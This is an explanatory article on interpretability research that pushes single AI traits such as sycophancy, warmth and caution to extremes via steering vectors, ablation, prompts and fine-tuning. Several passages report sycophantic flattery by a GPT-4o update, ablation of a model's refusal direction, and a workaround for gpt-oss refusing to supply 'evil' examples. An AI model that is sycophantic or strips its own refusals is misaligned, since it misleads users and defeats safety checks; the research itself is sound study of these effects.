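# Stress-testing AI character by pushing single traits to extremes

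## What does it mean to push one trait of an AI to an extreme?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in traits like how warm they are, how readily they agree and how often they give warnings. Researchers have begun to study these traits by making one of them, such as warmth or a tendency to invent facts, far stronger than usual, or by removing it, and then measuring whether and how the others change. The results could show how a model's traits are connected, and help developers predict, for example, whether making a model friendlier will also make it less truthful.

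### Where the default character comes from

Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the program processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts itself to predict what comes next at each point. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Continuing a document well often depends on understanding the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants for himself. Continuing that story plausibly requires some model of what each of them believes and wants. Because the training text is full of real and fictional people, a base model learns to imitate many characters.

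In post-training, the developer trains the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developer prefers. Marks and colleagues argue that this refines one of the many characters the base model can already imitate. The result is the model's default character, which is how it answers when nobody has asked it to play someone else.

Some of the evidence for this account comes from studying how dispositions form during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four of them (evil, sycophantic, impolite, humorous) in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from pretraining. Usable internal directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humour developed much later than the one for evil. Adding these early directions to the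 finished, post-trained model still shifted its behaviour in the expected way. The paper concludes that once a disposition has formed, post-training "only tunes its volume". This may understate the role of post-training. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and they note that traits carried over from pretraining may simply be easier to find with present methods than those added by post-training.

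Default characters also differ from model to model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of three models in their default mode with the activity associated with each of 240 traits. Google's Gemma 2 27B was closest to traits like calm and methodical, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B to pensive and educational, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to patient and diplomatic. In long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, all three drifted away from their defaults, along the direction the paper is named after. Because the default varies, experimenters have to measure it on the same questions as the altered model.

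### What counts as a trait

A trait is a disposition that shows across many situations, but it need not produce the same behaviour in all of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends. The person stays the same, and person and situation together predict the behaviour. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or candour across a wide range of questions and phrasings.

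The obvious way to measure a trait is to give the model a personality questionnaire. It works badly. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put a 300-item inventory to 56 models. Roughly half the items run in reverse, so that for neuroticism "I worry about things" has a counterpart in "I keep my cool". Suppose a respondent has a trait level and also a bias, a general leaning towards high or low numbers whatever the item. The trait raises the average on the forward items and lowers it on the reverse items, while the bias raises or lowers both. It follows that, across respondents,

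covariance (forward average, reverse average) = variance of bias − variance of trait.

A negative correlation between the two averages means respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. Across all five traits in the inventory, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number.

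An experimenter who pushes a trait to an extreme has to measure the model's behaviour, because models don't necessarily act the way they describe themselves. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that post-trained models describe themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic than base models do, and more consistently, but do not act in line with the traits they report. If an experimenter increased a model's agreeableness and then gave it a questionnaire, the results might show only a change in how it answers questionnaires.

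A model's behaviour can also vary between conversations, which makes a trait harder to measure. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 models behaved consistently across separate conversations. Stereotyped associations were almost perfectly consistent and honesty was partly consistent. Sycophancy, measured with a task in the style of Asch's conformity experiments, was not consistent at all, because it depended largely on how the conversation was framed. A sycophancy score therefore describes a model together with a set of questions, and a rise on one set is weak evidence that the model's character has changed. Sycophancy may still be a trait, since this result comes from only one task.

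### The experiment and its table

The experimenter picks one trait, the target trait, and makes it stronger or weaker. The altered and unaltered models then answer the same questions under the same settings. "Holding all else fixed" refers only to the questions and settings. The model's other traits can change, and the experimenter wants to see how.

Researchers can push a trait to an extreme by prompting the model to act it out, fine-tuning the model on examples of it, or changing the model's activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the model's stored numbers. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text, so changing them alters behaviour during an answer but leaves the weights alone. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks these methods by effort and effect. Prompting goes surprisingly far but is unstable, changing activations comes next, and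 training goes deepest. Its example of changing activations is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic released for a day in 2024 with one internal feature, for the San Francisco bridge, amplified. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge. The same method might amplify a character trait such as flattery.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a series of layers, 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Every later layer works from it, so anything an experimenter adds at layer 20 can affect all later computation, including computation unrelated to the target trait.

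Scoring answers by hand would take too long, so most studies use an LLM judge, a second language model that receives a written description of the trait and rates each answer, often from 0 to 100. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also had their judge rate coherence, meaning how fluent, relevant and intelligible an answer remains. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which compares the three levers over 50 behaviours, scored coherence and relevance alongside the trait. The judge's ratings need to be checked too. Lu and colleagues compared their judge with a human on 200 answers and found 91.6% agreement on whether an answer was harmful, which is probably easier to settle than whether it was warm. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, compared their judge with another judge model on three traits, using answers from a third model so that neither judge rated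 its own answers. This is a weaker check than comparison with a human, because two models can make the same mistake.

The results fit into a table with a row for each trait pushed and a column for each trait measured. The numbers in this one are invented. Each is a change in points on the judge's 0–100 scale, relative to the unaltered model.

| Trait pushed (invented data) | Warmth | Sycophancy | Caution | Inventing facts | Coherence |
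|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, up | +40 | +18 | −2 | +6 | −3 |
| Sycophancy, up | +9 | +45 | −12 | +15 | −5 |
| Caution, down | −1 | +2 | −50 | +3 | −2 |
| Inventing facts, up | −20 | −15 | −25 | +35 | −45 |

In the top row, the experimenter turned warmth up and its score rose by 40 points, so the intervention worked. Sycophancy also rose by 18 points, which is a cross-effect, a measured change in a trait that was not the target. Caution, the readiness to refuse, warn or hedge, barely changed. (Most real studies of caution measure only refusal.) Cross-effects need not be symmetrical, and here pushing sycophancy adds only 9 points of warmth. In the bottom row, nearly every score falls, coherence most of all, probably because the answers became nonsense and so no longer showed warmth, sycophancy or caution.

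A coupling is a consistent change in one trait when another is pushed. Calling a change a coupling means expecting it to recur with new questions and to vary in some regular way with the size of the push. A cross-effect is just a number in one cell, which might come from an odd set of questions or from general damage to the model. "Entanglement", "interference" and "bleed" are also used to mean much the same thing as "coupling".

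### Three questions to keep apart

People often ask together whether a trait can be pushed to an extreme, whether other traits change with it, and whether the same would happen in ordinary use. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

Some traits hardly respond to a push. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two open-weight models. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were already strong before any intervention, and the largest push raised them by an average of under four points on a 100-point scale. When the target trait hasn't moved, measuring the other traits reveals little about how they are coupled to it. If they don't change either, that doesn't show that the target is independent of them.

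The off-diagonal cells show whether other traits move. Zeng and colleagues also pushed two traits at once, for 171 pairs, but that experiment tests whether the two pushes interfere with each other. A trait could pass that test and still shift a third trait when pushed. This kind of inference most closely resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, which work out what a part of the brain does from what a patient loses when it is damaged. The classic pattern in these studies is the double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the example that damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension, from which neurologists infer that the two areas are relatively independent.

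That inference is less reliable than it looks. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks, including artificial ones, that have no separable parts. Damage in one place can also impair distant regions, an effect called diaschisis, which is the subject of *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage*. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the method on a simulated chip from early home computers, whose workings engineers know completely. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing some of the others stopped only one. Jonas and Kording call this last finding "grossly misleading",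 because the transistors carry out small general operations, such as addition, and are not specific to Donkey Kong or any other game. A direction inside a language model that changes sycophancy may likewise have a more general function.

An experimenter who alters a model's activations has more control than a neurologist studying a brain lesion. A lesion destroys tissue, and the brain may then reorganise, so the neurologist sees the damage and the compensation mixed together. The experimenter can undo the change, repeat it at ten different strengths on the same questions, and turn the trait up as well as down. Fine-tuning is more like a lesion, since further training can change much of the model at once.

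For ordinary use, a better comparison is with overload tests in engineering. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, distinguish two kinds that share a name. The first runs a product at a raised temperature, for example, to predict its lifetime at normal temperature, and needs a well-supported model of how heat speeds up failure. The second stresses a product severely just to find its weak points, and engineers must then trace the cause of each failure and decide whether it could occur in use. Skipping that step can lead to serious errors. In one study of light-emitting diodes, a new kind of failure appeared at the highest combination of temperature and current, and when engineers included those readings, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life under normal conditions.

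Pushing a trait to an extreme resembles the stress tests engineers use to find a product's weak points, and it can also produce failures that are irrelevant to ordinary use. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma hard away from their default character, the models slid into mystical, theatrical prose, which has little bearing on a request for help with a tax form. Engineers who test with extreme heat can often use a law from chemistry to relate their results to ordinary use, where the product is exposed to less heat. But users do not add numbers to a model's residual stream, and no established law converts an amount of steering into an amount of prompting or training. Evidence about ordinary use therefore has to come from ordinary use, or from something close to it.

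Training a model on one behaviour may change its other traits too. Marks and colleagues discuss models that expressed a wish to harm people after being trained only on insecure code. Their explanation is that training on a behaviour makes the Assistant more like a character who would behave that way, and such a character has other traits as well. Single traits also reach extremes outside experiments. Lambert recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI tuned an update of GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter everything and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Neither its offline evaluations nor its trials with users had caught the change.

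## How is a trait turned up, turned down or removed?

OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering by accident. To do this on purpose, and to a chosen degree, an experimenter needs a way to control flattery inside the model. Most methods assume that a trait corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the model's answers show more of the trait the further its activations lie along that direction. This is at best an approximation, but it lets an experimenter strengthen or weaken a trait with a few lines of arithmetic.

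### Finding the direction

The experimenter gets the model to show the trait in some answers and not in others, then compares the activations. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this for altruism in *Persona Vectors in Games*, using Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. They started from a one-sentence description of altruistic answers and had another language model write 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each dilemma five times after being told to be altruistic and five times after being told to be self-interested. A judge model scored the 500 answers from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then subtracted the average for the self-interested answers from the average for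 the altruistic ones.

Zeng and colleagues write this calculation as

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

The first sum runs over D⁺, the set of responses that show the trait, and the second over D⁻, the set of responses that don't. |D⁺| and |D⁻| are the numbers of responses in each set, and h(x) is the residual-stream activation at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of response x. The vector v is therefore a difference of means. It contains as many numbers as h(x) and points from the average activation for responses without the trait to the average for responses with it. If the trait is a character trait, v is called a persona vector.

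Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and most of the procedure now runs automatically. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only the trait's name and a short description. *PERSONA* (2026) applies the method to ten personality poles, such as introversion and extraversion. In its version, a strong language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide for the judge. Half of the questions are used to build the vector and the other half to check it.

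Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of responses have in common, such as being in English or being about charity, but keeps every difference between them, including those unrelated to the trait. If an instruction to flatter also makes a model warmer and wordier, the sycophancy vector itself will contain some warmth and wordiness. The method also fails if the model refuses to act out the trait, because D⁺ is then empty.

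The basic idea is a few years older than persona vectors. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition. *First-Order Steering* (2026) recounts that this method took the difference in activations between one pair of contrasting prompts. The same year, Rimsky and colleagues proposed contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs. Also in 2023, Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, a broader programme of reading and changing a model's internal states. Some of its methods use the direction along which contrasting activations vary most, instead of subtracting averages.

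*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) restates how contrastive activation addition works. The experimenter makes two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending with the answer letter that fits the trait and the other with the opposite letter. The experimenter then records the activations at that letter, the only place where the two texts differ. This contrast is much tighter than one between two freely written answers, so less stray wording affects the vector. But the vector captures the model picking an option, which may not be the same as writing in character at length. Like this vector, the refusal direction is a difference of means, between harmful and harmless requests.

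### Addition and ablation

Let h be the activation for one token at one layer. The simplest intervention is activation addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, a negative α pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged.

Directional ablation removes the trait's component instead. Suppose v has length 1. The projection of h on v, written h·v, measures how far h extends along v. To get it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Ablation subtracts exactly that much of v:

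h′ = h − (h·v)v

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Take h = (2, 1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection of h on v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2v, or (1.2, 1.6, 0), and gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose projection on v is zero. Addition with a strength of 3 gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), whose projection is 5.

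If a second trait lies along (1, 0, 0), its level is the first entry, which started at 2. Ablation lowers it to 0.8 and addition raises it to 3.8, although neither intervention targeted it. This happens because the two directions overlap. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.6, so each unit of movement along v moves the second trait 0.6 of a unit in the same direction. A third trait along (0, 0, 1) has no overlap with v and stays at zero under both interventions.

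The example is the simplest case of a cross-effect and covers only the readings at the layer where the experimenter intervened. Later layers do computation that isn't simple addition, so the third trait could still change in the model's answers, and the second could change by more or less than calculated.

### Zero is not the same as absent

Ablation treats a projection of zero as the absence of the trait. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that this assumption is unjustified. Models usually show some level of most behaviours, and their activations usually lie far from the origin, where every entry is zero. Setting a component to zero may therefore put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. When Marshall and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in a version of RWKV v5, a language model with an unusual architecture, the model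 wrote strings of digits and broken words.

Their affine variant removes the component and then puts back a normal amount of it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + (m·v)v

where m is the average activation over examples without the trait. With this correction, the same RWKV model wrote fluent text. In the worked example, suppose that examples without the trait have an average projection of 1.5. The affine variant then gives (1.7, 0.6, 0), and the second trait falls only from 2 to 1.7, where plain ablation took it down to 0.8. Some of the cross-effect of plain ablation can thus come from removing more of the component than an ordinary trait-free answer lacks.

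Marshall and colleagues then add a multiple of the difference of means to this formula. Whatever level the prompt produced, a strength of 0 now sets the trait to its average level in examples without the trait, and a strength of 1 sets it to its average in examples with the trait. Addition and plain ablation are both versions of the resulting formula with some terms missing.

Ordinary addition adds the same amount of a trait regardless of how much is already there. Marshall and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with two requests, one for career advice and one for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. When they used ordinary addition of the refusal direction, a strength of 0 left the model unchanged, so it gave the career advice and refused to help with the botnet. At a strength of 1, it refused both. With the affine method, it answered both at 0 and refused both at 1. The affine method's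 control isn't perfect, and in this model strengths of −0.5 and 1.5 worked better than 0 and 1. Because ordinary addition changes each answer from a different starting point, the same strength will make some answers far more extreme than others.

### Why removal and exaggeration are different tests

Ablation removes however much of the component is present, an amount that varies from token to token. Researchers normally use it without an adjustable strength, so it isn't the bottom end of a scale that has exaggeration at the top. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of five steering methods, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) searched over strengths from −3 to 3 for the methods that add a vector and used no strength setting for the two that ablate.

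The strength of ablation can be adjusted with a factor s, as in *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026): h′ = h − s(h·v)v. Setting s to 1 removes the component along v, 0.5 removes half of it, and a negative s amplifies it. In the worked example, s = −1 doubles the projection from 2 to 4. This amplification multiplies the existing component, so a token with no component along v is unchanged. Addition shifts every token by the same amount, including tokens where the trait would never normally appear.

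Ablation therefore tests whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on the component, while addition tests what happens when there is more of the component than usual. Amplifying sycophancy might make a model less cautious even if removing it doesn't make the model more cautious. If a model is rarely sycophantic, there may be little sycophancy to remove, so finding that its other traits stayed the same after ablation would be weak evidence that they are independent of sycophancy.

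The size of the increase depends on the strength, α. If the experimenter hasn't rescaled v, the difference of means, a strength of 1 moves an average trait-free activation to the average for answers in which the model was told to show the trait. Zeng and colleagues used strengths up to 2.5, and Sun and Zhang up to 5. At a strength of 3, the shift is three times the average gap between the activations for deliberately altruistic and selfish answers, so the activation usually ends up well past any that the model produces by itself.

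Sun and Zhang found that these pushes changed decisions as well as wording. In the Dictator Game, a player receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Without steering, Qwen gave 15 dollars on average. At a steering strength of 3, it gave up to 55. Its use of the word "kind" when explaining its choice rose from almost never to about once per answer.

Pushing altruism down worked less well. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but below that its offers in the Dictator Game and a related bargaining game rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may be a different direction rather than the opposite end of the altruism direction. If so, a negative α doesn't necessarily reduce a trait or produce its opposite, and the experimenter has to measure its effect.

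Ablation can also remove a trait's direction at one layer and barely change behaviour, so a projection of zero at that layer doesn't show that the trait is gone from the model. Dang and Ngo ablated directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear at the last layer of eight models, and the judged emotion moved by about three points out of 100 on average. They argue that refusal is much easier to remove at that layer because it depends on a few tokens near the start of a text, while emotional tone is spread across the whole text.

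Researchers often apply ablation and addition in different places, which also complicates comparisons between them. In *SteeringSafety*, the standard form of ablation removes the direction from the input of every layer and from the outputs of each layer's two main parts. Two of the three addition methods act at a single layer. When ablation and addition have different cross-effects, part of the reason may be that one intervened in dozens of places and the other in one.

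### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

An experimenter with a steering vector still has three choices to make, and each can change the result.

Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error. Marshall and colleagues found that a poor choice either did nothing or made the model write nonsense, and that layers near the middle worked best. Zeng and colleagues most often got the largest effect at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. The best layer can also depend on the method. When Siu and colleagues tried five methods of reducing explicit bias in Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer ranged from 8 to 18.

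The experimenter also has to decide which tokens to read the direction from, and which tokens' activations to change. Persona vectors are averages over the whole response, while Siu and colleagues read their directions from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Zeng and colleagues add the vector at every step of generation, and Marshall and colleagues intervene on all tokens, including those of the prompt. Changing activations on the prompt may alter how the model interprets the question as well as how it answers, so an apparent loss of accuracy could come from misreading the question.

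Strength values in different papers aren't comparable. Siu and colleagues rescale every direction to length 1, so a strength of 3 moves the activation by 3 units. Sun and Zhang don't rescale the difference of means, so a strength of 3 moves the activation by three times the length of that difference. A trait also doesn't rise in proportion to strength. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model preferred answers showing a concept to matched answers showing its opposite. The preference (as log-odds) rose in a roughly straight line for small pushes, then bent and flattened out. The model's ability to produce any sensible answer was highest with almost no push and fell as the push grew in either direction. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that amplifying a trait makes text incoherent sooner than suppressing it does.

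Even with a well-chosen strength, the apparent size of the change depends on how the experimenter measures it. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model has cost another player 100 dollars and decides how much to pay back. When the strength increased from 0 to 5, the judge's altruism rating tripled, but the amount the model paid rose by only 50%.

Siu and colleagues made these choices by searching. They tried every second layer between a quarter and four-fifths of the way through the model, along with every whole-number strength if the method had a strength setting, and kept the combination that did best on a separate set of questions. In their main experiments, they also rejected any combination that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. In a stress test, this filter discards the interventions with the largest side effects before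 anyone measures them, though it is sensible if the aim is a usable product. Siu and colleagues also ran the search without the filter, which is more informative for a stress test.

Searching for the best strength can also hide a bad vector. For explicit bias, the best strength for contrastive activation addition was 2 in Qwen 2.5 7B but −3 in Llama 3.1 8B, even though both vectors came from the same data and recipe. At least one of them probably wasn't tracking bias as intended. An experimenter can catch this by checking that the target trait rises with positive strengths and falls with negative ones, and not just that some setting improves the score.

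### Prompts and fine-tuning

The experimenter can also write a system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of the conversation, instead of changing the activations. The system prompts in *What Can We Actually Steer?* begin with "You are" and then describe the persona. A trait's strength is harder to specify in words than in numbers. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) built prompts from five adjectives for a trait and created three levels of strength by putting "a bit", nothing or "very" in front of the adjectives.

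Prompts and steering vectors seem to act partly on the same thing. When Sun and Zhang told Qwen to be altruistic, without steering it, its activations moved along the altruism vector. Telling it to be selfish made little difference compared with no instruction. Either the model was already fairly selfish in these games, or selfishness lies in some other direction.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned ten separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one for the high end and one for the low end of each of five personality traits. They used a collection of 100,000 dialogues, with 10,000 for each copy. The original model scored 4.24 for agreeableness on a five-point scale. The copy trained on agreeable dialogues scored 4.69, and the copy trained on disagreeable ones scored 1.33. Agreeableness started near the top of the scale, so there was much more room to lower it than to raise it.

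A fine-tuned model need not be a single fixed point. Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2022 to treat the effect of training as something that can be added and subtracted, a technique called task arithmetic. Sun and colleagues apply it to personality:

new weights = original weights + α × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between give intermediate personalities, and values above 1 exaggerate the trait beyond what the training produced. At α = 1, the disagreeable model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goals. At α = 2, it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game". Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 as α varied, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a rival method that adjusts individual neurons. Scores on a general test of following instructions stayed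 stable over the same range of α.

Subtracting the weight change mostly fails to produce the opposite trait. Sun and colleagues subtracted each of the ten weight changes from the original model. Subtracting the change learned from low-openness dialogues should have raised openness, but the score fell from 4.24 to 3.44. They describe subtraction as working in both directions, but in the scores they report, all ten subtractions left the trait below its original level. The altered models also began to answer personality questions with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings.

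Sun and colleagues attribute this to overlap among the ten weight changes. All of them came from training on emotionally expressive dialogue, so each contains a general ability to chat as well as a particular trait, and subtracting one removes some of both. A persona vector largely avoids this problem because it is the difference between two sets of answers from the same model, so what they share cancels. The weight changes are differences from a model not trained on the dialogues, so the general chat ability does not cancel. Adding the weight change learned from low-trait dialogues is therefore a better way to turn a trait down than subtracting the one learned from high-trait dialogues.

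### How the levers compare

| Lever | Access needed | Cost | How to undo it | Reachable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text input only | Almost nothing | Delete the prompt | Whatever the model will act out, in a few coarse degrees |
| Adding a vector | Activations | Hundreds of answers, then a search over layers and strengths | Stop adding it | Continuous, up or down, past normal levels |
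| Ablation | Activations | The same, usually with no strength to search over | Stop ablating | From the present level down to zero, or to a trait-free average |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Thousands of examples and a training run | Reload the old weights | One level per training run |
| Weight arithmetic | Weights before and after training | One training run, then almost nothing | Reload the old weights | Continuous, past the trained level; unreliable when subtracted |

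An outsider who uses a model through a chat window can change only the system prompt. Changing activations requires running the model oneself, so studies by outsiders mostly use open models of modest size. Zeng and colleagues needed 9.6 hours on one high-end graphics processor to test activation changes for a single trait in Qwen3-8B at five layers and six strengths. Most of that time goes into generating and scoring answers, which an equally thorough test of a prompt would also require.

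Xu and colleagues show that changing activations and changing weights are more alike than they look. Many of the steps inside a layer multiply the incoming activation h by a table of weights W and add a fixed list of numbers b. All the methods that they compare fit one formula:

output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Fine-tuning changes W and sometimes b, while adding a steering vector changes only b. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ make the strength of any of these methods adjustable. For a step with 4,000 numbers going in and 4,000 coming out, full fine-tuning can change about 16 million values. LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning, restricts ΔW to the product of two thin tables and learns 64,000 values at a typical small setting. A steering vector has 4,000 values.

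In the formula, a change to b is the same for every input, while the effect of a change to W depends on h. A steering vector for warmth therefore pushes equally hard whether the user is grieving or wants a proof checked. Fine-tuning can teach a model to be warm with the grieving user without changing how it treats the other. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) adds that fine-tuning changes only what a layer adds to the residual stream, whereas steering after the layer changes that addition together with everything already in the stream, so neither method can reproduce everything the other does. This difference alone may cause a cross-effect to appear under steering but not after fine-tuning.

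It isn't clear that steering can push a trait further than a good prompt can. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared trait scores at the same level of coherence. Adding fixed vectors at every layer beat prompting in two of three models, and a method that also adjusted the strength for each activation beat it in all three. But on a test of practical instructions, simple versions of that method could not reproduce the effect of a prompt for every type of instruction. Sun and colleagues found that prompts worked best for setting all five personality traits at once. The correlation between the intended and measured levels was 0.83 for prompts and at most 0.65 for weight arithmetic, though the two methods did about equally well when judged on the wording of the models' self-descriptions.

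## Which traits can be pushed, and which resist?

Some traits move much further than others, whichever method an experimenter uses. The widest survey so far is the 53-trait audit by Zeng and colleagues, which covers Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Nineteen of the traits are generic, such as sycophancy, humour and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Seventeen describe how a clinician talks to a patient, eight describe how a teacher treats young children, and nine "agentic" traits describe how a model goes about a task.

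### Natural, steerable and intractable

Zeng and colleagues measure a trait's gain as how much its judged score rises when steering strength goes from 0 to their maximum of 2.5, averaged over five or more layers. They call a trait steerable if it gains at least 10 points out of 100. A trait is natural if it gains less than that, typically because the model already scores 70 or more without steering. A trait is intractable if the model refuses to write the examples needed to build the vector.

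Averaging over layers gives a smaller gain than pushing at the best layer. *PERSONA* compared five layers in Qwen2.5-7B. At a strength of 1, the carelessness vector raised the score from about 3 to 84 at layer 20, but to no more than 18 at any of the other four. Averaged as in the audit, the gain would be only 23 points.

All nine agentic traits were natural in both models, as were six of the eight teaching traits, including patience and gentleness. Playfulness was steerable in both models, and passion was steerable only in Qwen. Of the 19 generic traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss. Zeng and colleagues treat this gap as exploratory because the two models differ in family, size and post-training, any of which could explain it.

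A board-certified psychologist independently judged which of the clinician traits were desirable. The models' default behavior matched these judgments on 16 of 17 traits. Another clinician might judge some traits differently, since psychotherapists disagree, for example, about how much advice to give.

The traits that moved most were mainly exaggerated or undesirable. In Qwen, the largest average gains were in hyperbole (42 points), impoliteness (41), rigid adherence to a checklist (39), inventing facts (39) and adopting the patient's perspective as its own (37). In gpt-oss, they were in hyperbole (46), playfulness (40), excessive validation (35), sycophancy (33) and over-interpretation (30). Zeng and colleagues ran no random-vector controls, so any strong disturbance to the model could have produced some of these gains. They also kept per-prompt scores for only 22 of the 53 traits and report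 the gains without error bars.

Another weakness is that gpt-oss was both a subject and the judge. The comparison with a second judge used answers from a third model, so it can't show whether gpt-oss was lenient towards its own answers.

### Traits at the top of the scale can still fall

"Natural" suggests that a trait is a fixed part of the model's character, but the label depends partly on the scale. A trait that starts at 95 can't gain 10 points, however strongly its vector affects the model. The better test is to push it down, which Zeng and colleagues did not do systematically. *PERSONA* did, and these are some of its scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

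| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Calm | 55 | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| Compassionate | 72 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

Dependability, calm and compassion barely rise when pushed upward, so they would look natural in the audit. But a modest negative push lowers them by 19 to 41 points. To find out what is coupled to one of these traits, an experimenter should therefore suppress it.

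Zeng and colleagues also called some traits natural that were neither strong nor easy to raise. Four of the natural traits in Qwen, and five in gpt-oss, scored below 70 without steering. Humour is on their list of the most natural traits in gpt-oss, yet the largest push towards it lowered its score by 27 points. That looks more like a faulty vector, or a model writing badly, than a stable sense of humour.

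Self-interest is hard to push for some other reason, because it starts near zero and has plenty of room to rise. *PERSONA* attributes this to safety training. That may be right for self-interest, but training against a trait doesn't generally make it hard to push. Developers also train models not to be rude, flatter users or invent facts, and these traits were among those that moved most in the audit. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that in OLMo-3 the first stage of post-training, on example dialogues, reduced only impoliteness, while a later stage, on preferences, reduced evil and sycophancy. Steering could still raise all three traits afterwards.

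### A refusal to supply examples

A model may have a trait even if the trait is hard to bring out. Because gpt-oss refused to act evil, the standard method produced no vector for that trait. Zeng and colleagues took a vector from a fine-tuned relative of the model that did not refuse, and it worked in gpt-oss. The answers were rated about 62 out of 100 for evil on average, but with a standard deviation of 44, they ranged from thoroughly evil to not evil at all.

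Some refusals survived in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This reasoning began to move towards harmful content and then returned to the developer's policy. "Intractable" therefore describes the result of applying one extraction method to one version of a model. It isn't evidence that the model lacks the trait or that nobody could bring it out. Six of the 106 combinations of trait and model had this label, and Zeng and colleagues tested recovery for only one.

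### Dispositions, roles and formatting

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, a version of the study *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) looked for a pattern across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the model's average trait score under steering with its score when given only a prompt describing the persona.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
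| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. A vector might make a model sound like a scientist, but it doesn't give it the facts of Curie's life. This fits the way the vector is made, because averaging over many answers keeps what they share, such as a tone, and loses facts that appear in only one or two.

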